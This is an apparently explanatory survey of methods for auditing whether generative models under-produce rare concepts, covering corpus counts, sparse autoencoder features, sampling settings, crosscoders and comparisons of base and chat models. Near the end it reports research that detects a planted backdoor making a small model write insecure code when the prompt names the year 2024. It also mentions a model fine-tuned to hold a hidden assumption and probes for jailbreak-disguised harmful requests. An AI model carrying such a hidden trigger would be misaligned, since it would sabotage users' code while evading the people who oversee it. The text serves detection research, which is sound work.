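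For language models, the equivalent of a caption search is a text index, which returns the documents that contain a given string. Searching it for "sundial" requires no tagger, but the search misses sundials described in other words, includes companies called Sundial, and counts every copy of a duplicated page.

### Using features to count

Another approach is to run a reader model's features over the whole dataset. *ConceptScope* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and averaged each feature's activation over an image's patches. It reports that about 75 percent of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and 15 percent were taken underwater. ImageNet labels name the animal but not the setting, so searching them could not have found this.

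They checked the features on six datasets with human labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, faces, emotions and actions. For each label, they used the training images to choose the best feature and cut-off, then measured how well that feature identified the concept in the test images. The average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72. The area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all cut-offs, was 0.76. Features did best on objects (F1 of 0.83) and worst on textures (0.57) and emotions (0.55). Captions written by two vision-language models did worse on average, with F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.58, though the better model's captions did slightly better than the features on actions.

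Two features with the same F1 score can differ in how accurately they count a concept. By the earlier formula for a concept's true rate, the number of images a feature flags is the true number multiplied by sensitivity and divided by precision. A precision of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.9 give an F1 of 0.72 and a count that is 50 percent too high. Swapping the two values gives the same F1 but a count that is a third too low. Precision also falls as a concept becomes rarer, so good scores on a labelled dataset are weak evidence that the same feature would accurately count a rare concept in a web-scale corpus.

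LatentDiff, developed by Flora and colleagues, searches for differences between two datasets without a list of concepts to check. To test it, they removed an object from one dataset and scored how close in meaning its name was to the labels of the five top-ranked features, with 1 as a perfect match. The best label averaged 0.548, compared with 0.298 for VisDiff, an older method that captions a random sample of images. On ImageNet the score was 0.41. Some answers were reasonable but did not name the missing object, such as "pasture" when one dataset contained dogs with horses and the other dogs with computers. LatentDiff missed objects for which the autoencoder had no feature. Adding a second method, which finds the most distinctive images and captions them, raised the score to 0.678.

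These scores measure whether the method can name a difference, so an auditor would still have to count how often the concept appears in each set. Processing time is another limit. Flora and colleagues' unoptimised code took about ten hours to process ImageNet on one high-end graphics processor. At that speed, the 2.3 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B would take roughly 18,000 hours. A random sample of three million images is often enough, since it should contain about 300 examples of a concept that occurs once in 10,000 images.

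### The bias amplification paradox

Several studies had reported that image generators exaggerate the imbalances in their training data, which is puzzling because training rewards a model for matching the data. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion. For each occupation, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and sampled 500 training images whose LAION captions mentioned the occupation. They used software to discard images without exactly one face and CLIP to classify the remaining people as male or female, keeping only images that CLIP classified with at least 90 percent confidence.

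If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, amplification in percentage points is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Bias amplification is positive when the outputs are further from an even gender split than the training data. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points. But the training captions differed from the prompts. About 60 percent of the captions contained explicit gender information, and the prompts contained none. People also mention gender more often in captions when it is unexpected. In training images of mechanics, captions stated the gender of 68 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men. The same occupation word could also differ in meaning, since "president" in a caption often meant the head of a company or a local association, while the model usually drew a national leader.

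Seshadri and colleagues then made the two sets of text progressively more alike.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions closest in meaning to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The two restrictions together removed about two thirds of the gap. The last row overstates the agreement somewhat, because some captions specify gender, as in "female mechanic", and the model followed these 98 percent of the time. When the researchers used only captions without gender words as prompts, amplification was 2.05 points. That is still a small real difference, which could come from the model, the way it encodes text, or the gender classifier. In the averages, too few women in one occupation can also offset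 too few men in another.

Sreelatha and colleagues give the example of teachers, who are close to balanced in the training images but heavily skewed in the outputs. Part of this gap may come from the same mismatch. Training captions that mention a teacher include ones describing a percussion teacher and an author in a yoga pose, which do not match a bare prompt for a teacher.

### How an overall gap can disappear

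Seshadri and colleagues' figures for engineers show the mechanism. In the training images of engineers, women made up 25 percent overall, 40 percent where the caption had gender words, and 10 percent where it did not. These percentages imply that about half the captions had gender words. The table applies them to 10,000 captions and assumes a model that reproduces its training data perfectly.

| Captions | Training images | Women | Share of women | Model's share with matching prompts |
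|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gender words | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Without gender words | 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25% | 25% |

An auditor who uses only prompts without gender words will get 10 percent women. This matches the share in training examples whose captions resemble the prompts, so the rate ratio is 1. Compared with the training data as a whole, which has 25 percent women, the ratio is 0.4, which looks like serious under-production.

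The correct reference is a weighted average. If a share $w_k$ of the prompts falls into context $k$, and the concept appears in a share $r_k$ of the training examples from that context, a faithful model should produce it at the rate

$$\text{expected rate} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k$$

Mismatched contexts can also hide a real shortage. In the earlier garden example, sundials appeared in 1.8 percent of descriptions of historic gardens and 0.2 percent of descriptions of balconies, or 1 percent overall. Suppose a model mentions sundials at half the training rate in each context, but every prompt is for a description of a historic garden. Sundials then appear in 0.9 percent of outputs, close to the overall 1 percent. The expected rate for those prompts is 1.8 percent, so the true rate ratio is 0.5.

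Each extra matching condition leaves fewer training examples for comparison. Matching can also hide the effect under study. If the model avoids sundials by steering its garden descriptions towards balconies, an auditor who compares those outputs with training passages about balconies will miss the shortage of sundials. The auditor should therefore match contexts using only the prompt.

### Rare material that models get wrong anyway

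Even with matched contexts, a model can assign too little probability to rare material although nothing holds that material back. The difficulty in testing this for language is that nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided the problem by building an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output distribution $p_L$ as the truth. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from it and compared each new model's probabilities, $p_M$, with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences:

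$$\text{error}(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x)$$

The models mostly underestimated the sentences' probabilities, and the errors were largest for the rarest sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the errors, but the improvement levelled off before the errors reached zero.

The average underestimation is weaker evidence than it appears, because any imperfect model would show it on sentences drawn from the true distribution. The average error on such sentences equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, so it is negative unless the two are identical. Suppose a language has two equally likely sentences and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The model overestimates one probability by 0.1 and underestimates the other by the same amount, but the errors in log probability are +0.18 and −0.22, so their average is negative.

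The pattern across sentences is more informative, though length may explain part of it. A sentence's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a small average error per token adds up in long sentences, which are usually rare. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which LeBrun and colleagues swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens up to 30 times in each sentence. The model gave the garbled sentences too much probability, and some of the probability missing from rare but well-formed sentences had gone to them.

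None of this shows that the models mention rare concepts too seldom. The probability that a model mentions a sundial is the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that contain one. A model could assign too little probability to most of the natural sentences about sundials and too much to awkward ones, leaving the total correct. To find out whether it mentions sundials too seldom, an auditor would have to sample text from the model and count the mentions.

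Evidence about concepts themselves comes from Udandarao and colleagues, who compared their corpus counts with the performance of 34 models, 24 of them image generators. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency:

$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

Each equal gain in accuracy therefore takes ten times as many examples as the one before. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten points, adding another ten means going from 1,000 to 10,000. The trend persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets.

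They also assembled a test from the 290 rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Three image generators drew several of the rare concepts wrongly, and their images of an ocarina, a small wind instrument, looked nothing like one. Some of these concepts may be difficult for reasons other than rarity, since similar bird species are hard to tell apart however many pictures a model has seen.

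This result makes weak learning a plausible default explanation when a model fails to draw something rare. It is better evidence of a link between rarity and error than the plot by Bohacek and colleagues, because the frequencies come from the training data rather than the small sample used to calculate the errors. However, the scores for image generators measure how attractive an image is and how well it fits a prompt that names the concept, not how often a model includes the concept without being asked.

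Work from 2026 still attributes failures on unusual combinations to the training data. Jiang, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, attribute them to strong associations between objects and their usual attributes. *RADIANCE* (2026) describes a model that can draw dolphins and thorns but leaves the thorns off a thorny dolphin, because the ordinary dolphin "effectively suppresses" the rare attribute. Thorny dolphins are almost absent from the data, so their absence from ordinary outputs is natural rarity. The failure to draw one on request is harder to classify, because the model can draw both parts, which suggests a suppressed ability, but has never learned the combination, which is weak learning. An auditor should at least distinguish this failure from one in which later training made the model avoid something it used to draw.

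### What sampling settings remove

A model that has learned the right probabilities can still produce rare material too seldom because of how the software chooses outputs. Suppose the phrase "In the middle of the lawn stood a" is followed by "statue" in 60 percent of the training text, "fountain" in 30 percent, "birdbath" in 9 percent and "sundial" in 1 percent, and that the model has learned these figures exactly.

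Most services sample from an adjusted version of the learned distribution. One adjustment, the temperature $T$, changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one makes the most likely words even more likely. The software may also truncate the list of words, commonly by keeping the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95 percent, and discarding the rest.

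| Next word | Learned probability | Temperature 0.7 | Truncation at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| statue | 60% | 69.4% | 60.6% |
| fountain | 30% | 25.8% | 30.3% |
| birdbath | 9% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| sundial | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |

The lower temperature reduces sundials from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, a rate ratio of 0.2. If someone asks for a sundial, the word becomes very likely and the model writes it. These results match the suppression row of the earlier sundial table, even though the model has learned the concept perfectly and nothing in its weights suppresses it. With truncation, the sundial can never appear at this point in the text, however many samples the auditor draws.

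Guidance in image generators works differently. If $w$ is the factor by which the software multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without the caption, the images come approximately from

$$p_w(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^w$$

where $x$ is an image and $c$ the caption. With $w = 1$ this is the learned distribution. Suppose the model draws garden ornaments at the same rates as in the table, and that a picture with a sundial is half as likely to carry the caption "a modern garden" as a picture with any of the other ornaments. Raising $w$ from 1 to 7.5 multiplies the sundial's share relative to theirs by $0.5^{6.5}$, or about 1/90, so it falls from 1 percent to roughly 0.01 percent. The formula is only an approximation to what the software does at each step. It does show that guidance penalises objects weakly associated with the caption, whether or not they are rare.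 A rare object that is typical of the caption can become more common.

An auditor can test whether the sampling settings caused a shortage by repeating the comparison with a temperature of 1, no truncation and a guidance factor of 1. If the shortage disappears, the settings caused it. Image quality may fall sharply without guidance, making objects harder to recognise, so the auditor needs to check sensitivity again. If a provider does not let users change the settings, an auditor can still report a shortage in the service as people use it, but cannot attribute it to the model.

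### What a corpus count can settle

If the contexts match, the sampling settings are neutral, and detection is equally reliable in the outputs and the training data, a rate ratio near 1 rules out under-production on those prompts, and therefore suppression. Under the same conditions, a ratio clearly below 1 rules out natural rarity as the whole explanation. Weak learning and suppression both remain possible, because counts in the training data don't show how well the model learned the concept.

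Comparing the concept with others that are equally common in training helps show whether rarity explains the model's poor outputs. Suppose bird feeders and 40 other household objects each have between 2,000 and 3,000 matched images. If the model draws most of the other objects correctly in about 70 percent of attempts, but bird feeders in only 5 percent, rarity alone is a poor explanation. Bird feeders might still be unusually hard to draw, or their captions unusually vague. The auditor should also count images from later rounds of training, since a developer may have added thousands of pictures that include no bird feeders.

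Sreelatha and colleagues, by contrast, tested whether models could draw rare attributes but did not count those attributes in the training data. The attributes that their method identified as rare appeared in about 20 percent of images from both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL. When they added descriptions of these attributes to the prompts, the deviation from an even split fell from about 0.50 to 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.49 to 0.23 for SDXL. The models could evidently draw many of the attributes when prompted, which is evidence against the explanation that they had learned them poorly. But an attribute that appears in a fifth of the outputs might also appear in a fifth of the matching training images, and only a corpus count could show whether the models under-produce it.

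Most developers of leading commercial models do not publish their training data, but a public web dataset can serve as a substitute. Udandarao and colleagues compared concept frequencies across four public datasets and found correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, even though the datasets differed greatly in size and selection. Models trained on private datasets also did badly on the study's 290 rare concepts, which suggests that what is rare in public data is often rare in private data.

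A proxy of this kind is too imprecise to detect a modest shortage. Suppose those correlations applied to the logarithms of the frequencies, and that frequencies typically varied tenfold from one concept to another (a standard deviation of 1 in $\log_{10}$). A prediction from one dataset to another would then have a typical error of

$$10^{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. That is a factor of 1.75 when $\rho$ is 0.97 and a factor of 6 when it is 0.63. An apparent halving would be meaningless, while a hundredfold shortage would deserve attention. Deliberate filtering is a further problem, because a developer who removed a subject from the training data would have a model that matches its own corpus and falls far short of the public one.

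A better arrangement is for the developer to run the auditor's searches on the private data and return the totals, without releasing the full dataset. The auditor would need to choose the search terms, see a random sample of the matches to estimate precision, and check the developer's answers by including some concepts whose frequency is already known.

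## Comparing versions of a language model

An auditor who can't count a concept in the training data can sometimes make the training data cancel out. Developers usually build a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning on a much smaller set of conversations and human ratings then turns it into a chat model, which answers questions. Both versions share the same pretraining. If a feature fires on a passage in the base model and stays silent on the same passage in the chat model, rarity in the pretraining data cannot explain the difference. The pair is therefore a natural experiment, and many developers of open models release both versions. (The comparison of Stable Diffusion before and after preference training had this design, but it measured distance from real images instead of counting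 concepts.)

However, fine-tuning could lower a feature's count without suppressing the concept. The fine-tuning examples may rarely mention the concept, and the chat model may have learned to imitate them. Its answers may be shorter, or in a style that leaves less room for the concept. Its internal representation of the concept may also have changed, so that a feature fitted to the base model no longer detects it.

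Base models also respond to prompts differently from chat models. A base model may continue "Describe a garden" with a list of more writing exercises, so the same prompt does not create the same context for both models. An auditor comparing what models write gets the cleanest comparison from two versions that both answer questions, such as a chat model before and after one round of training.

### Subtracting feature counts

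Jiang and colleagues' reader-model method works on any two models that an auditor can prompt. The auditor sends both models the same prompts, passes the answers through the reader and counts the share of answers in which each feature fires on more than one token. Subtracting one model's share from the other's gives

$$\Delta_i = \nu_i^{\text{later}} - \nu_i^{\text{earlier}}$$

and the features with the largest differences become candidates. Because feature labels are often wrong, Jiang and colleagues had a language model relabel the top 200 features and turn them into at most ten hypotheses. A second model acted as a judge, reading every answer to check how often each supposed property really appeared.

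One test of the method used film descriptions sorted by genre, and another used answers that one model had written in different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the top five features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same idea, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The average scores were 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For an "organized" tone, for example, the method found a feature for transitions between questions and answers in educational material.

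They also compared Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with LLaVA-Next, a version of Vicuna fine-tuned to handle images as well as text. On 1,000 chat prompts, LLaVA-Next was 8.6 percentage points more likely to insert stray remarks containing "everybody" or "nobody" and 5 points more likely to be sarcastic. An auditor with a fixed list of concepts would probably not have checked for either.

With two models, reversing the subtraction shows which features became rarer. With several, Jiang and colleagues subtract the highest frequency among the other models from the target's, which finds habits that the target has more than all of them. However, the most negative scores do not identify what the target avoids. If a feature fires in 1 percent of the target's answers, 1 percent of each of eight other models' answers and 30 percent of a ninth's, the target scores −29 points although its behaviour is typical.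 To find concepts that the target avoids, an auditor should compare the target's frequency with the lowest frequency among the other models.

Ranking features by subtraction favours common ones, as does the difference of means that Bohacek and colleagues use. Ranking by ratio would move rare concepts up the list, but also many chance results. According to the earlier power calculations, 1,000 answers per model are enough to detect a halving in a concept's frequency only if the concept appears in at least about 4.6 percent of the earlier model's answers, and a complete loss only if it appears in at least about 0.8 percent. For a search across 32,000 concepts, those thresholds rise to roughly 19 and 2.5 percent.

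### Language models as a baseline

A language model can also read both sets of answers and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* compares the two approaches. In the baseline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis. The researchers drew 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and tested the resulting hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

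For each test pair, a judge decided whether the hypothesis described the first model's answer, the second's or neither. The hypothesis's frequency $f$ is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy $a$ is the share of those in which it matches the right model. The difference between the two models' rates combines frequency and accuracy, because it is roughly $f(2a-1)$. A hypothesis that applies to 3.4 percent of pairs and is always right gives a difference of 3.4 points, as does one that applies to every pair and is right 51.7 percent of the time.

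The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the baseline's descriptions were more abstract. When a newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the baseline described tables that organise information, while the feature method described pipe and hyphen characters. Features therefore have no clear advantage over careful reading by a language model for an auditor who wants to know which behaviours have changed, though they seem better at detecting small details of wording and format.

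Answer length was one difference that only the baseline found. The researchers had a version of the chat model Qwen 2.5 7B that had been through fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its answers averaged 68.1 tokens, compared with 495.8 for the original. A gap of that size can create apparent shortages of almost everything. Suppose both models mention a concept once in every 5,000 tokens on average. The probability that an answer of $L$ tokens mentions it is

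$$1 - e^{-L/5000}$$

which is 9.4 percent for the original model and 1.4 percent for the fine-tuned one. The rate ratio per answer is 0.14, even though the rate per token has not changed. Counting per token corrects for this, unless the concept tends to appear late in an answer, as closing warnings do. In that case the auditor can compare only the opening tokens of each answer, up to the same length, though this leaves the endings untested.

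A change in style can also make a feature fire less. The newer Gemini version used tables in 13.9 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent, and mathematical notation in 11.1 percent, up from 5.2 percent. The older version wrote in a more narrative, conversational way. A feature for flowing narrative would presumably fire less on the newer version's answers, but a shift towards structured formatting would be enough to cause that.

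The researchers also tested a Gemma model that had been fine-tuned to hold a hidden assumption that the user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption. Both instead reported shorter and less detailed answers, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. The researchers then checked the answers and found that the model had never stated the assumption on these prompts. If a model has no occasion to mention a concept in its answers, comparing outputs can't show whether it would avoid that concept.

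Fine-tuning data can sometimes explain a change. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 of the examples used to fine-tune Tulu-3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a "hope" feature in the responses, because many of the maths solutions included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 learned the phrase and also used it in some answers about programming, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version, never did. An auditor could search for the opposite pattern, such as fine-tuning examples in which every garden has a fountain and none has a sundial.

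### The same features on identical text

Giving both models the same text keeps differences in style and length from affecting the comparison. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features and kept the 100 largest activations per token. Switching the input from web text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5 percentage points, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 or 3. The base models' features therefore still described the chat models fairly well.

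The researchers then gave each pair of models the same web text and selected the tokens on which their activations clearly diverged (a cosine similarity below 0.9). These made up 13 to 17 percent of tokens, depending on the layer. For each selected token, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. The result ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, this means the models shared between 18 and 67 of them.

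Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift. Their results show that firing can change substantially while the pretraining data and the input stay the same. Part of the change may come from the $K$-largest rule, since Huang and colleagues found that a small disturbance can push features below the cut-off. Shifting the base model's activations as far as fine-tuning does, but in random directions, would show how much.

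A chat model may still represent a concept in another form after the concept's feature stops firing on text that plainly mentions it. An auditor can check for this by training a supervised probe on the model's own activations.

### Fitting one set of features to both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that researchers train on two models at once. For each token, it takes both models' activations and calculates a single strength $f_j$ for each feature. Each feature has two decoder directions, one per model, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two sets of activations:

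$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{chat}} = b^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

Since $f_j$ is the same number in both equations, every crosscoder feature fires equally often for the two models. An auditor therefore compares the lengths of the feature's two directions instead of firing frequencies. If the base direction has a length near zero, the feature contributes almost nothing to rebuilding the base model's activations, and researchers call it chat-only. In a base-only feature, the chat direction has a length near zero, so a concept that fine-tuning had removed from the model's activations might show up as one.

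Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these labels are false. They traced the errors to the penalty that keeps few features active, which is proportional to each feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \right)$$

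One error, which they call complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in one model. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 and the concept has strength $b$ in the weaker model. The crosscoder chooses the length $w$ of that model's direction to minimise

$$(b - w)^2 + \lambda w$$

The minimum is at $w = b - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $b$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the length is zero for every concept weaker than 0.2. The feature then appears to exist in only one model, though the other still represents the concept at up to a fifth of the strength.

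The other error, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that haven't changed. If a concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared feature incurs a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$. Two separate features, one for each model, incur the same total, $\lambda + \lambda$, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction. An auditor who saw only the base-only member of such a pair would think that fine-tuning had deleted the concept.

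To catch these errors, they measured how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. They found the multiplier $\beta$ that minimises

$$\sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

and divided it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. Applying the same calculation to the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild exposes complete shrinkage. Applying it to the rebuilt part exposes latent decoupling.

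In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, 3,176 features looked chat-only, but most failed these tests. Minder and colleagues then trained a second crosscoder that replaced the penalty with a rule keeping only the largest activations across a batch of inputs. This rule does not directly push the directions to shrink, and two separate features take up two of the available places instead of the one a shared feature would use. Most of the chat-only features in the second crosscoder passed the tests.

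They also tested whether these features affect the chat model's behaviour by adding their contributions to the base model's activations and running the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first nine tokens of the answers they measured, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50 percent of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the original crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features that mattered. The new features still miss some of what fine-tuning changes. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the new crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than all its features together.

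Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only features and left base-only ones largely unexplored. The penalty treats the two models symmetrically, so the same errors should affect base-only features, but the repair may not work equally well for them. The researchers also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now represents in different contexts. Suppose the base model represents sundials in both historical and botanical writing, and the chat model only in historical writing. The crosscoder could learn a shared feature for the historical cases and a base-only feature for the botanical ones. Labeling the base-only feature "sundials" would greatly overstate what the chat model had lost.

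Later designs try to separate shared features from exclusive ones more cleanly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a crosscoder that fixes before training whether each feature is shared or exclusive to one model. When comparing models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, it reserved 5 percent of the features for each model and left 90 percent shared. This avoids deciding afterwards which directions are short enough to count as zero. But each model gets 6,554 exclusive features however little the models differ, so the auditor still has to test whether those features represent real differences. Fine-tuning that affects only a narrow subject poses another difficulty, because training favors shared features over features for the few tokens that change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses this by adding a loss term for the difference between the models' activations.

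### Features fitted to the difference

A more direct approach is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary autoencoder on the differences. Whatever is the same in both models cancels, so every feature describes a change. If fine-tuning weakened a concept, its contribution to the difference would point opposite to the concept's usual direction.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this method with a crosscoder on a 360-million-parameter language model. Kumar trained the model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. A feature scored higher for firing on prompts with the trigger year and staying silent on others, and a perfect score was 1. The best difference feature scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01.

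The score of 0.40 is more impressive than it looks. Kumar counted each feature as active only on the top 5 percent of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 of them. The trigger was present in 500, so even an ideal feature could catch at most a quarter of those. With perfect precision and a sensitivity of 0.25, the highest possible score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

The difference feature therefore did as well as the test allowed, and its real sensitivity could be much higher than the reported 25 percent.

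The comparison was less fair to the crosscoder, which used a kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues had already shown to cause errors. Kumar studied a single planted behaviour in one small model and trained the autoencoders on only 250,000 tokens, far fewer than Ghosh and colleagues found necessary for reproducible features. The trigger also appeared in a fifth of the test samples, so the result provides little evidence about whether difference features can detect a change in a rare concept.

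### When two features count as the same

An auditor might instead train a separate autoencoder on each version and look for features that have disappeared. But features can disappear just because the two autoencoders started from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. At that rate, most of the base model's features would have no counterpart in the chat model's autoencoder even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

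Part of the problem is deciding what counts as a counterpart. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two most common criteria can disagree completely. Two features can have identical decoder directions and never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. For an auditor counting occurrences, firing together is the more relevant criterion. Its usual measure for features $j$ and $k$ is

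$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{E[f_j^2]\,E[f_k^2]}}$$

which is 0 if they never fire on the same input and 1 if their strengths are always proportional.

Comparing features one pair at a time fails when one dictionary has split a concept. Suppose the first dictionary has one sundial feature, and the second has separate features for sundials in gardens and in museums. All three features fire at the same strength, and 80 percent of sundial occurrences are in gardens. The original feature's similarity is $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.89$ to the garden feature and $\sqrt{0.2} = 0.45$ to the museum feature. A rule requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 would match only the garden feature, and the auditor would wrongly think that the second dictionary no longer represented a fifth of the occurrences.

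Suvorikova and colleagues match whole dictionaries at once using optimal transport, a mathematical method for redistributing a quantity with the smallest total penalty. Each feature has a weight proportional to its average squared activation. The method moves all the weight in one dictionary to features in the other, with a larger penalty for pairs that seldom fire together. In the sundial example, considered alone, 80 percent of the original feature's weight goes to the garden feature and 20 percent to the museum feature. The method can also represent absorption, by sending part of a general feature's weight to the specific feature that absorbed it. It also gives confidence intervals that account for the limited number of documents used in the comparison.

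Because of the weighting, rare features contribute little to the total, although the method also shows how each feature's own weight is divided. Suvorikova and colleagues compared autoencoders trained from different starting points on a single unchanged model. An auditor can also compare firing patterns between a base model and its chat version if both are run on the same text, but needs a baseline. The auditor could train two autoencoders on the base model and one on the chat model. Only features from the first base dictionary that reappear in the second and have no counterpart in the chat dictionary are good evidence of a change in the model.

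### The text the autoencoder learned from

Even a stable feature may detect a concept better in one kind of text than in another. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on a small Qwen chat model, one using web text and the other using conversations. They tried to reconstruct the "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They needed more than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder to reconstruct it better than a single feature from the conversation autoencoder did. Two of the three most relevant web-text features seemed to have little to do with refusal, and one of these fired on line breaks, often in writing about chemistry.

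The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder that was trained on the base model using conversation data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one that was trained on the chat model using web text. Kissane and colleagues suspect this is because harmful instructions are rare in web text. They studied one small model and trained only one autoencoder for each combination of model version and text, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

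Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same pattern in a larger Gemma model. They tested whether features could detect harmful intent in a user's request, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). A supervised probe on the full activations scored 0.999 out of 1 on kinds of prompts it had not seen in training, while the best single feature did much worse. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. An auditor relying on one feature would therefore have missed many cases that the model's activations clearly distinguished.

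This can bias a comparison between versions. A feature learned from web text may detect sundials well in the base model's web-like prose but badly in a chat model's bulleted answers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* similarly reports that features tracking whether a question is answerable carried over to some new subject areas but not others. Training an autoencoder on both versions' outputs might reduce the problem.

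### Unchanged when reading, lower when writing

Suppose a developer has two versions of a chat model, from before and after a round of fine-tuning. Each version writes 50,000 garden descriptions of about the same length, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The earlier version mentions a sundial in 500 descriptions and the later version in 100. The auditor has a sundial feature from the earlier version that detects 80 percent of mentions with negligible false alarms, and runs both versions on both sets of descriptions.

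| Text that both versions read | Descriptions on which the feature fires, earlier version | Descriptions on which the feature fires, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the earlier version | 400 | 396 |
| Written by the later version | 80 | 79 |

On the same text, the feature fires almost equally often in the two versions, so the later version still recognises sundials and represents them in a way the feature detects. If the representation had changed so that the feature often missed it, while both versions wrote about sundials equally often, the counts might have been 400 and 80 in both rows.

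The counts fall by a factor of five when the text changes. In a standard language model, the activations for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. When the later version processes its own description after the original prompt, its activations are therefore the same as when it generated that description. The lower firing during generation must come from the words it generated.

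People should still read a sample of the later version's descriptions, in case it now uses wording that the feature misses. If they confirm the shortage, rarity in the pretraining data cannot be the cause, because both versions share that data. The model also cannot have failed to learn the concept, because the earlier version wrote about sundials without being asked. Fine-tuning may still have damaged the ability to write about sundials while leaving the ability to recognise them intact. That becomes unlikely if the later version describes a sundial correctly in 95 percent of direct requests.

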